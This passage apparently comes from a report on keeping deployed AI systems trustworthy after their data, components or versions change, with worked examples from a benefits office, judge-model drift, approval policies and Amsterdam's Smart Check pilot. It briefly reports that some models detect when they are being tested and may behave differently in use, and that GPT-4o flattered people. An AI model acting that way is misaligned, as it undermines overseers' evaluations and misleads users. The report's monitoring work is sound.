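Using these checks together helps to locate a change. If the inputs have shifted but the fixed cases still get their old outputs, the scorer is the same but is receiving different figures. If the fixed cases get new outputs and nobody has recorded a new version, a supplier may have replaced something. The office can investigate this with the permutation test. If errors rise while the inputs and the fixed cases both look normal, the rules may have changed, or the caseworkers may be checking less carefully.

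### Comparing this month's inputs with the baseline

People who monitor risk models often use stability indices alongside measures of ranking and calibration, according to *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026). The population stability index is a common one. Staff divide an input into bands and compare the share of cases in each band with its share in the baseline:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

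Here *p*ᵢ is the baseline share of band *i* and *q*ᵢ is its current share. The index is 0 if none of the shares have changed. Suppose the document reader has begun to record unreadable rents as zero.

| Rent | Baseline share | Share this month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 5% | 0.0644 |
| Low | 29% | 28% | 0.0004 |
| Middle | 40% | 38% | 0.0010 |
| High | 30% | 29% | 0.0003 |

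The total is about 0.066. By a common rule of thumb in lending, a total below 0.1 counts as stable, so the office would take no action, even though the document reader now gets one rent in 25 wrong.

Comparing the count with the variation expected by chance would lead to a different conclusion. Among 800 claims, the office would expect about 8 with no rent but finds 40, which is more than 11 standard deviations above the expected number. But with a million claims, the same method would flag a shift of 0.2 percentage points that makes no practical difference. The office therefore needs to look at each band separately and decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

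Even a large change in the inputs may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should depend on whether errors have increased. They trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted images. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although this is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added artificial fog to photographs, and only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

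Some performance measures can also mislead. *Which Loans, Not How Many* notes that a change in the mix of cases can change measures of ranking. For example, if this month's claimants resemble each other more than last year's did, they are harder to rank, so the AUROC may fall even though the scorer estimates each person's risk as well as before.

### How many confirmed answers it takes

To measure errors directly, the office needs claims for which it knows the correct answer. Suppose 5% of its decisions were wrong at release, and it wants to notice a rise to 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of claims it needs is

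$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.07 \times 0.93}}{0.07 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 820$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 820 claims, the office would expect 41 mistakes if the error rate had not changed and about 57 if it had risen to 7%. It should raise an alarm at 52 or more mistakes.

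This calculation treats the 5% baseline as exact. If the office had to estimate the baseline from a sample of old claims, it would need about 1,740 claims from each period.

Suppose the office decides 200 claims a week, and its caseworkers have time to work out the correct answer for 40 of them, chosen at random. The next table shows how long it would take to detect the rise. In the second and third rows, the rise affects only self-employed people, who make up 10% of claimants.

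| Situation | Confirmed answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 5% to 7% for everyone | 820 | 21 weeks |
| Errors rise only for self-employed people, and the office tests them separately | 820 from that group | 4 years |
| Errors rise only for self-employed people, and the office tests the overall rate | about 74,000 | 36 years |
| Errors rise for everyone, but answers arrive a year late | 820 | 73 weeks |

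The time in the third row is so long because the overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%. Testing self-employed claimants separately is much faster, but it would still take 41 weeks even if caseworkers checked every one of them, 20 a week.

Experiments with language models show the same problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated monitoring chatbot answers on several topics. When quality fell slightly on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics missed the drop at all three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same rates.

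When answers arrive late, mistakes affect people for longer. Over 73 weeks, the office would decide 14,600 claims and make about 290 more mistakes than at the old rate. The earliest answers may also be unrepresentative, because simple cases close quickly while disputed ones take months. A faster substitute, such as the share of decisions corrected within a month, would help only if the office had confirmed that this share rises and falls with the true error rate.

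### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

Few managers would wait 21 weeks before looking at the results. But the 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. If the office ran a separate test on each week's claims, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Repeated tests that reuse earlier data produce false alarms more slowly than tests that use new data each time, because their results are correlated, but the risk of a false alarm still grows with each test. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary statistical bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they calculated it once, but soon exceeded that when they recalculated it as data arrived.

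Li tested what the paper describes as standard industry practice, in which staff repeat a significance test at the 5% level on the most recent data after every new observation. In simulations where nothing had changed, this method raised false alarms in 75% of those with chatbot answers and 67% of those with text summaries. In simulations that did contain a change, some of its apparent successes were luck, since the alarm came before the change in 16 of the 60 runs with chatbot answers.

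The office could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% among 52 weekly tests. Each test would then have a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, but the tests would detect fewer real changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections are more cautious than necessary when successive tests share data.

### A test that allows continuous monitoring

An alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often someone checks them.

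1. Decide what counts as an error, how large a rise is tolerable (*ε*), and what chance of ever raising a false alarm is acceptable (*δ*).
2. Use a sample with known answers to calculate an upper bound *U* on the error rate at release.
3. Whenever a new correct answer arrives, calculate a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when *L*ₜ > *U* + *ε*.

One way to get the lower bound is to place imaginary bets against an error rate. To bet against 5%, the office starts with a pot of 1. It multiplies the pot by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 for every wrong decision and by 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.979 for every right one. If the true error rate is 5%, the pot doesn't grow on average, because 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the pot ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check the pot every day for years and raise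 an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm. The lower bound is the lowest error rate that such bets have not yet ruled out.

If the error rate is 7% from the start, the pot reaches 20 after a little over 800 answers on average, which is similar to the fixed test. If the rate is 10%, it takes only a little over 200, or about five weeks, and the office does not have to wait for a planned end date.

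A long record of good performance delays the alarm. After 1,000 answers with a 5% error rate, the pot will typically have shrunk to about 0.03, and bringing it back to 1 would take about 900 answers at a 7% error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution that starts a new test with every answer and raises an alarm when any test reaches its limit. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, so the office has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm. To guarantee an average of at least a year, or 2,080 answers, between false alarms, it would have to raise the limit from 20 to 2,080. Detecting a rise to 7% could then take about a year.

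The baseline also has to be precise enough to detect a rise. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 cases with known answers, the upper bound on the error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. The office could therefore never establish a rise from 5% to 7%, however long it waited, because the rate might have been 7% from the beginning.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

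All these tests need correct answers, which the office never gets for the claims it pays unchecked. Suppose that in one year the office flags 1,000 claims and caseworkers find 600 overpayments among them. Another 90 overpayments go undiscovered among the 9,000 claims it pays unchecked. If that number rises to 270 the following year, the records of flagged claims will look the same as before, but the scorer will have caught only 69% of overpayments, down from 87%.

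Treatment distorts the records in a different way. A hospital can't record what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so a patient whom treatment saves counts as a mistaken warning, as in the intensive care simulation. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without treatment, and treatment saves 20 of them. The records show 20 deaths, so 80 of the warnings look wrong. If a better drug saves 30 the next year, the records show only 10 deaths and the model appears less accurate, although its warnings were just as good.

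The random checks that help with retraining also reveal these missed overpayments. The 40 weekly checks in the earlier calculation give a fair estimate only because caseworkers choose them at random from all claims, including those the office would have paid unchecked. If caseworkers can skip a claimant who seems honest, the sample no longer represents all claimants.

These checks place a burden on people who have usually done nothing wrong. The office has to examine the affairs of 820 households to collect 820 answers, and a delayed payment could leave some of them behind with their rent. It could pay first and check afterwards, but it might then have to ask for money back. It could also check self-employed people more often to detect errors in their claims sooner, but this would put more of the burden on them, and the office would have to consider whether equality law allows it.

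A check cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. For that, the hospital needs a hold-out set like the invented clinic's, with the same risk of preventable harm. There are ways to reduce this cost:

- If treatment is scarce, the hospital can allocate it by lottery. When nurses can visit only 80 of 100 flagged patients, drawing lots creates a comparison group without reducing the number of visits, although a sicker patient may lose a place to a healthier one.
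- It can hold back treatment only from patients just above the threshold, who probably have the least to lose. The result then applies only to patients like them.
- An ethics committee can limit the duration in advance and stop the comparison early if patients come to harm.

When treatment is clearly life-saving, none of these justifies withholding it. The hospital then has to estimate the hidden outcomes from assumptions about how well treatment works, and it can't fully check those assumptions.

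### What practitioners report

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a survey of these difficulties as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees. (The report gives a total of more than 250, but these figures add up to 216.)

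Attendees said they lacked good sets of correct answers to measure performance against. According to one of the reviewed papers, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. Without them, staff often have no reliable way to tell whether a language model's output is right.

Attendees also asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted thresholds for when a deviation calls for review or correction. One attendee asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Another asked how to monitor drift when interventions closely follow the monitoring, which is another form of the problem of hidden outcomes.

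Finally, the records that staff need are often scattered across many machines. In a group of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Even in the benefits office, staff may be unable to trace a wrong score back to a misread form if the document reader and scorer use different numbers for the same claim.

Rao and colleagues collected views and published statements but did not measure how common each problem is or test any solutions. Their work focuses on generative AI, although they consider it relevant to other kinds. It shows that experienced people consider these problems unsolved, but it can't show which problem causes the most harm. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before the recent experiments on automated judges.

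### When the judge drifts too

People cannot read everything a language model writes, so many organisations have a second model score the first one's output against written criteria. The second model is called an automated judge, or LLM-as-a-judge. If the average score falls, the product may have got worse, but the judge may also have changed.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of replacing a judge model with a newer version. They had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a manager who read only the justifications might have missed the problem.

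If a funder had selected the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new Mistral version would have changed 59% of the selection. Some of that change would have happened without the update, because scores also vary when the same version runs twice. Zhang and Yang estimate that the update added 14 percentage points to this ordinary variation.

Newer judges were not consistently stricter. The new Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The Mistral fault also did not appear when the same two versions reviewed computer code, so an organisation has to test a new judge on its own kind of material. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before any switch, with a different response to each result:

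| What the audit finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The new judge gives nearly everything the same score | Do not use it |
| It ranks the cases in a different order | Score the cases again, or keep the old judge |
| All its scores are higher or lower, but the order is the same | Adjust the scale |

The audit thresholds are only a proposal. The team set them after seeing some of the data, then tried them on two other pairs of models. Zhang and Yang also describe an earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which compared eight judges from two model families. Only the step from the smallest model to the next size up reliably improved accuracy.

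Li offers a way to detect a change in the judge while the system is running. An organisation stores a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored, called anchors, and regularly has the judge rescore some of them. A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them change, the judge must have changed. Li tracks these scores with the kind of betting test described above.

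In simulations, Li replaced one Gemini model with another that gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new outputs, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of output. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs.

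Too few anchors can lead a monitor to attribute a change to the wrong component, which can be worse than missing the change. When Li made the judge artificially much harsher, the monitor with the smaller set of anchors wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. The larger set eliminated this error for chatbot answers and reduced it to 5 of 60 runs for summaries. These results come from one author's simulations with stored data, so they need confirmation in a working service.

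Anchors also miss some drift. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with human reviewers because the cases have changed. A judge that scores ordinary letters well may misjudge letters about a new benefit, and old anchors contain no such letters, so detecting the problem requires new human scores. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company's system in which people review about 300 explanations a week. The sample favours newer items, where drift is most likely, and includes explanations that the judge rejected, so that reviewers can find both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The judge fails the check if its agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer's. The team then revises the judge's instructions but keeps the old ones in case the revision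 makes things worse.

A sample of 300 would be more letters than the benefits office sends in a week. A small organisation would have to review fewer outputs and accept slower detection, as it does with errors in its risk scores.

The tests by Li and by Zhang and Yang used chatbot answers, summaries, research proposals and code reviews, so their figures may not apply to agents that take long sequences of actions. Agents are also harder to monitor. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that long agent tasks strain their resources. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when they are being tested and may therefore behave differently in ordinary use.

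For some actions, though, the office can use a short program instead of a judge. The program can check whether every letter states the correct appeal deadline, and it will apply the same rule next year. Similarly, the owner of the invented refund agent could count refunds to customers who were not owed one. That count would have risen while the agent's ratings were still improving.

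## What a test result still proves after something changes

Suppose the benefits office tested its risk scorer in January and found that 95% of its decisions were right. In September, the director wants to tell the city council that the scorer is about 95% accurate. The January test supports this statement if four premises are true:

1. The system is the same as the one the office tested.
2. The connected systems are the same.
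3. Today's claims are similar to the test claims, and the same answers are correct for them.
4. The test measured what matters.

If a premise is false, the January test no longer shows that the scorer is 95% accurate, although it may still be. Part of the test result often still holds, however.

| Change | Premise it removes | What the January test still supports |
|---|---|---|
| The office retrains the scorer | 1 | A baseline for judging the new version |
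| The document reader's supplier releases a new version | 2 | The scorer's accuracy on figures like those the old reader supplied |
| More claimants are self-employed | 3 | The error rate within each group |
| A new law changes what counts as income | 3 | The results for claims that the law doesn't affect |
| A court requires the office to justify differences between groups | 4 | The accuracy figure, which doesn't answer the court's question |

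In the third row, the office may not need a new test. It can calculate the overall error rate for any new mix of claimants, as long as it recorded the results by group and the error rate within each group has stayed the same.

The fourth premise can also be false from the start. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its other results could not show whether GPT-4o flattered people. Fairness tests have a similar limit. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report by the researcher Weerts for the Dutch human rights institute. Fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but they can't determine whether the difference is justified.

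### Contracts between components

Engineers can make the second premise easier to check by writing a contract for each component. A contract consists of an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines a component as satisfying its contract if the guarantee is true whenever the assumption is true, so the contract guarantees nothing when the assumption is false.

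The benefits office might write these two contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Forms have the current layout, with weekly rent in box 7 | It reads the weekly rent correctly on 98% of forms |
| Risk scorer | The weekly rent is correct on at least 98% of claims | It makes the right decision on 95% of claims |

The office then redesigns its form, and box 7 is now for monthly rent. The document reader still copies "800" from the box accurately, but the scorer treats it as weekly rent, more than four times the real figure. Neither model has changed, and both would still pass their old tests. But the document reader's assumption is now false, so its guarantee no longer holds. The scorer's assumption depended on that guarantee, so the 95% figure is no longer supported either.

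The office can also use the contracts to repair the argument. It could add a short program that converts monthly rents to weekly ones, then test the reader and the program together on the new forms. If 98% of the weekly rents are correct again, the scorer's test is valid without a rerun, provided nothing else has changed. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses the same reasoning to break the verification of a large system into smaller parts. Components that depend on each other, like the two agencies that exchange risk scores, need more complicated rules, because each one's guarantee is the other's assumption.

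An office that counts only broken contracts can miss the problem. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a case satisfies a contract if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. Before the redesign, the document reader satisfied its contract on 98% of forms. If half of all forms now have the new layout, the contract's assumption fails for them, so they all count as satisfying it. The share of forms that satisfy the contract rises to 99%, even though about half of the rents are wrong. So the office has to monitor the assumptions as well as the guarantees.

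*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a contract specify units, the period a figure covers and how a component reports something it doesn't know. It also recommends that components report when an assumption has failed instead of passing on a doubtful figure as if it were sound. In the benefits office, a form reader that checked the version number could have stopped at the first redesigned form.

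A contract protects the next component only if it covers everything that component relies on. The improved document reader, which misread fewer forms but was too confident about its mistakes, would have met any contract that mentioned only the error rate. The contract would also have had to guarantee that most misread forms got a low confidence score.

### Why language models are harder to cover

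*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* calls finding usable assumptions and guarantees the main challenge, even for simpler neural networks. An assumption about the letter-writing assistant's inputs would have to describe the claims and messages it can handle, but people can write anything in a message. Nobody can precisely check an assumption such as "the message resembles those in the test".

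An agent that writes letters can produce many different acceptable ones, so its behaviour is no easier to guarantee. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore defines a class of acceptable outcomes for an agent, which can include solving the problem, declining with a reason or passing the case to a person. Someone still has to write a procedure for checking whether an outcome belongs to that class. If the procedure uses another language model, its verdicts can drift too.

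Guarantees for agents usually have to be probabilities too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) deals with how to combine these probabilities when components may not fail independently. Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are independent, all ten steps succeed in about 60% of tasks. If each failure falls on a different task, only 50% of tasks succeed, and if all the failures fall on the same tasks, 95% succeed. An office that has tested each step separately can count on only 50%.

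The office can still make parts of the guarantee firm. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance. The examples below apply them to the rule that every letter must state the appeal deadline.

- Prompt-only: the instructions ask the model to state the deadline.
- Code-checked: a program looks for the deadline in each draft and rejects drafts without it.
- Capability-bound: the model never writes the deadline, because a program adds it to the finished letter.

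When an office relies only on a prompt to guarantee how a model behaves, a supplier's update can suddenly remove that guarantee. GPT-4, for example, largely stopped following an instruction to reason step by step after an update. A check in the office's own code works the same way whichever model wrote the draft.

### Small losses that add up

Approval rules often tolerate a small loss, since a new version may be cheaper or better in some other respect. Suppose the office approves any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. The first version is right on 90% of claims, and each of ten updates loses exactly one point. Every test is correct and every approval follows the rule, but accuracy has fallen to 80%. With a tolerance of *ε* and a first version of accuracy *a*₀, the rule guarantees only that after *n* updates

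$$a_n \geq a_0 - n\varepsilon$$

If the office had compared each update with the original, it would have rejected the second one, which had 88% accuracy. But this rule can miss a large drop from one update to the next. If the first few updates raised accuracy to 96%, a later one could lower it to 89% and still pass.

Researchers who study drug trials call the gradual loss bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same problem for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). An update could lose up to 5 percentage points of sensitivity or specificity but had to improve at least one of the two. They compared several approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version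 in use at the end.

| Each update is compared with | Proposals get slowly worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall | Retraining on more and more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| The original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 80.1% |
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

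In the first scenario, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal could therefore pass as an improvement on the version before it, although every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The policy that compared each proposal only with the previous version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by more than 7 points.

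In the second scenario, comparing new versions with the original worked badly because the original was weak. Even versions much worse than their predecessors were still better than the original, so the policy approved about 42 updates, and quality rose and fell with that of the proposed updates.

Comparing each update with every approved version avoided both problems. Even a good test sometimes passes a bad update, and the risk grows with every test, so this policy also limited the expected number of bad approvals. The stricter tests delayed good updates. With large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3%, versus 77.1% under the policy of comparing each update only with the previous version.

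These results assume that patients stay the same. In another simulation, the proposals were worse on average but sometimes looked better for a while. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a version that nobody had updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such error limits hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is the third premise. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic policy can limit errors forever without giving up many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

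### Testing and releasing a new version

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK's Cross Government Testing Community, tells public bodies to retest a model whenever its data, its version or the software around it changes. The usual method is a regression test, which reruns stored cases to check that what worked before still works. Public bodies can add a case for every fault they fix, so that the test catches the fault if it returns.

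Regression tests can cover an agent's manner as well as its answers. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* proposes giving each version of an agent the same prompts, some of which put it under pressure, for example by disputing a correct answer. Comparing its response with its response to a calm wording of the same prompt shows whether the pressure made it give way. But regression tests do not show how an agent will handle new kinds of case, and they become less informative if developers adjust each version until it passes.

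The office can test a new version on current claims by running it alongside the old one. Both versions score every claim, but caseworkers use only the old version's scores. The office learns how often the two versions disagree, and staff can examine the claims they disagree on before the new version affects anyone. The test can't show how caseworkers would respond to the new scores or how claimants would adapt, because nobody acts on those scores.

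In a staged release, the new scores take effect, but at first for only a few people. The office might use the new version for a random 5% of claims, then 25%, then all of them. Rare faults can get through the early stages. Even if 300 claims pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%. A small stage also can't reveal effects that depend on using the new version for every claim. If the new version flags twice as many people, the caseworkers' queue barely grows at 5% of claims but doubles at 100%, and caseworkers may then rush their checks.

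### Why going back may not work

If a release goes wrong, the office can roll back to the previous version. This is fast and usually sensible, but it depends on the old version still working with the systems around it.

Suppose the office trained a new scorer on monthly rents when it redesigned the form, and two months later finds that the new scorer misses many overpayments. The old scorer expects weekly rents, so restoring it alone would bring back the earlier mistake. The office can't restore the old form either, because thousands of people have filled in the new one. To use the old scorer again, it has to add the program that converts monthly rents to weekly ones and test the two together.

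Connected systems can also complicate a rollback. The tax authority may have retrained its own model on the new scorer's output, or an agent may have filled its memory with notes that its older version misreads. The supplier may have retired the old version. A rollback also doesn't reverse decisions that the faulty version influenced, so staff have to find and review those claims.

A rollback is therefore another change and needs its own test. The office can prepare by storing each version with the settings, data formats and versions of connected systems it was tested with. It can also keep the old version running in parallel for the first few months, so staff know whether it still works on current claims. If neither version works, people have to take over. Boban's framework calls for a tested way to stop the system and return to manual work, though Boban warns that staff may have lost the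 necessary skills by then.

Some limits can stay in force through all these changes because they are outside the model. Zheng and colleagues describe a design for vehicles and other machines in which a monitor watches a learned controller. If the monitor detects a dangerous action, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. The benefits office could use a program that blocks any payment above the legal maximum and, if the scorer flags more than 15% of claims in a week, sends every claim to staff. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends giving such limits their own version numbers, since they may change more often than the behaviour they restrict.

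An outside limit reduces the harm a changed model can do, but it doesn't show that the model's other decisions are good. If the scorer flagged the wrong 10% of people, the 15% limit would never take effect. The limit also needs correct inputs. If a payment check used a misread household size, it would apply the wrong maximum. The fallback has to be safe too. Stopping a vehicle is often safe, but stopping all housing payments would leave people unable to pay their rent.

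### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used several of these methods on a welfare system and still got a result its tests had not predicted. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate, a task caseworkers were doing by hand. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

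Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

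The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

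These figures depend on how the city defined fairness. It chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because this reflects how the burden of needless investigations falls on different groups. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show that another measure reverses the result:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
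| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

If groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, a model generally can't be equal on all such measures at once.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other applications, it did the opposite. Afterwards, the two groups were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In the city's internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

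The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, presented these results as advantages of the new approach, stating that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than a member of staff. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

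The live pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. It flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

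The cause of the reversal is still unclear. People in the pilot applied more than a year after those in the first trial, so the third premise may have failed. The training data also differed from ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse concludes that the threshold was probably too low. That would explain the excess flags and would have been easy to correct, but it wouldn't explain the reversed bias.

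Staff may also have changed how they judged the flags. The city admitted that deciding whether an application deserved investigation was partly subjective, and investigators may have decided differently once their decisions had consequences. Chance could also have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, with 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women wrongly flagged, the difference would have been only about 1.4 standard errors. If the rates of wrongful flags had been higher, the same 22% relative difference would have been much stronger evidence of a real disparity.

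The fourth premise was doubtful too. Lighthouse found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants and that reweighting had widened the gap. The city's bias analysis had not covered parental status.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. Some of the team had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

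Stopping use of the model prevented it from doing further harm, but returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision with consequences. It is unclear how the two processes compared during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare them.

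Lighthouse could not see individual records, and the city failed to exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, so small differences in these results deserve little weight. The reversal is better supported because the city found it too.

### Freezing every component

Any update can invalidate a test, so an office might prefer to keep the model, instructions, thresholds and software at the versions it tested until it replaces the whole system. The first premise would then stay true, and so would the second for any connected system the office controls. The US regulator of medical devices long approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In two of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the version that nobody updated performed best, because most of the proposed updates were bad.

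Their other simulations show that freezing a model can mean missing large improvements. When developers retrained a model on more and more data, its sensitivity rose to about 95%, while the frozen version stayed at 57.4%. The frozen version had learned from only 20 patients, so it had unusually large room for improvement. In the more realistic hospital simulation from Perth, retraining every six months nearly halved the average error in bed forecasts.

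A rough calculation shows when freezing makes sense. Suppose a scorer loses *d* percentage points of accuracy a month as its surroundings change, and an update every *T* months restores them. Each update has a 10% chance of containing a fault that costs 6 points for one month. The average loss in percentage points is then

$$\frac{dT}{2} + \frac{0.1 \times 6 \times 1}{T}$$

| Time between updates | Fast change (*d* = 0.2) | Slow change (*d* = 0.01) |
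|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 year | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| 5 years | 6.01 | 0.31 |

If the surroundings change quickly, the office should update every few months. If they change slowly, yearly updates are better, and even going five years without an update does little damage. Better testing before each release lowers the chance of a fault, which makes frequent updates more attractive. The office has to estimate *d* from its monitoring, and a new law could change *d* suddenly.

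The calculation leaves out faults that someone can exploit. If researchers publish a security hole in the software that runs the scorer, attackers can learn about it, and a frozen system stays vulnerable. Freezing the system also can't stop claimants, laws or suppliers from changing.

An office can treat different parts of the system differently. It can keep the scorer and its threshold fixed between planned reviews, as Scotland did with the model behind its emergency admission score. It can stop an agent from saving new notes until someone has approved them. Security patches should not wait for the next review, but the office can run its regression tests on each patch before installing it and release the patch in stages if there is time.

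## Duties of public bodies when an AI system or its surroundings change

A public body has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. Suppose a benefits office holds back a claimant's payment in March, and she asks for the reasons in October. The office has to explain how its risk scorer used the figures it had in March. If the supplier has since replaced the document reader and nobody kept the old reader's output, staff can only describe the current system, which didn't process her claim.

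Public bodies also have to treat people equally, and buying a model doesn't pass this duty to the supplier. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition in public places. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the court did not accept the supplier's commercial confidentiality as an excuse. Under English law, the equality duty continues after a system is introduced, so a check before first use does not cover later versions.

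Many public services also depend on old databases that another authority built for a different purpose. For example, a tax register might hold annual income, while housing support depends on income in a particular week. The register's owner may not know every office that copies data from it, so a change of format can affect many services without warning.

A shop with a bad chatbot may notice customers leaving, but a benefits office with a bad scoring system gets no such warning because claimants can't choose another provider. Those it harms most may also be the least able to complain.

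### When EU law treats a changed system as new

The EU AI Act has a detailed legal test for changed systems. The Act's strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the office's scorer would probably count. Before release, the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

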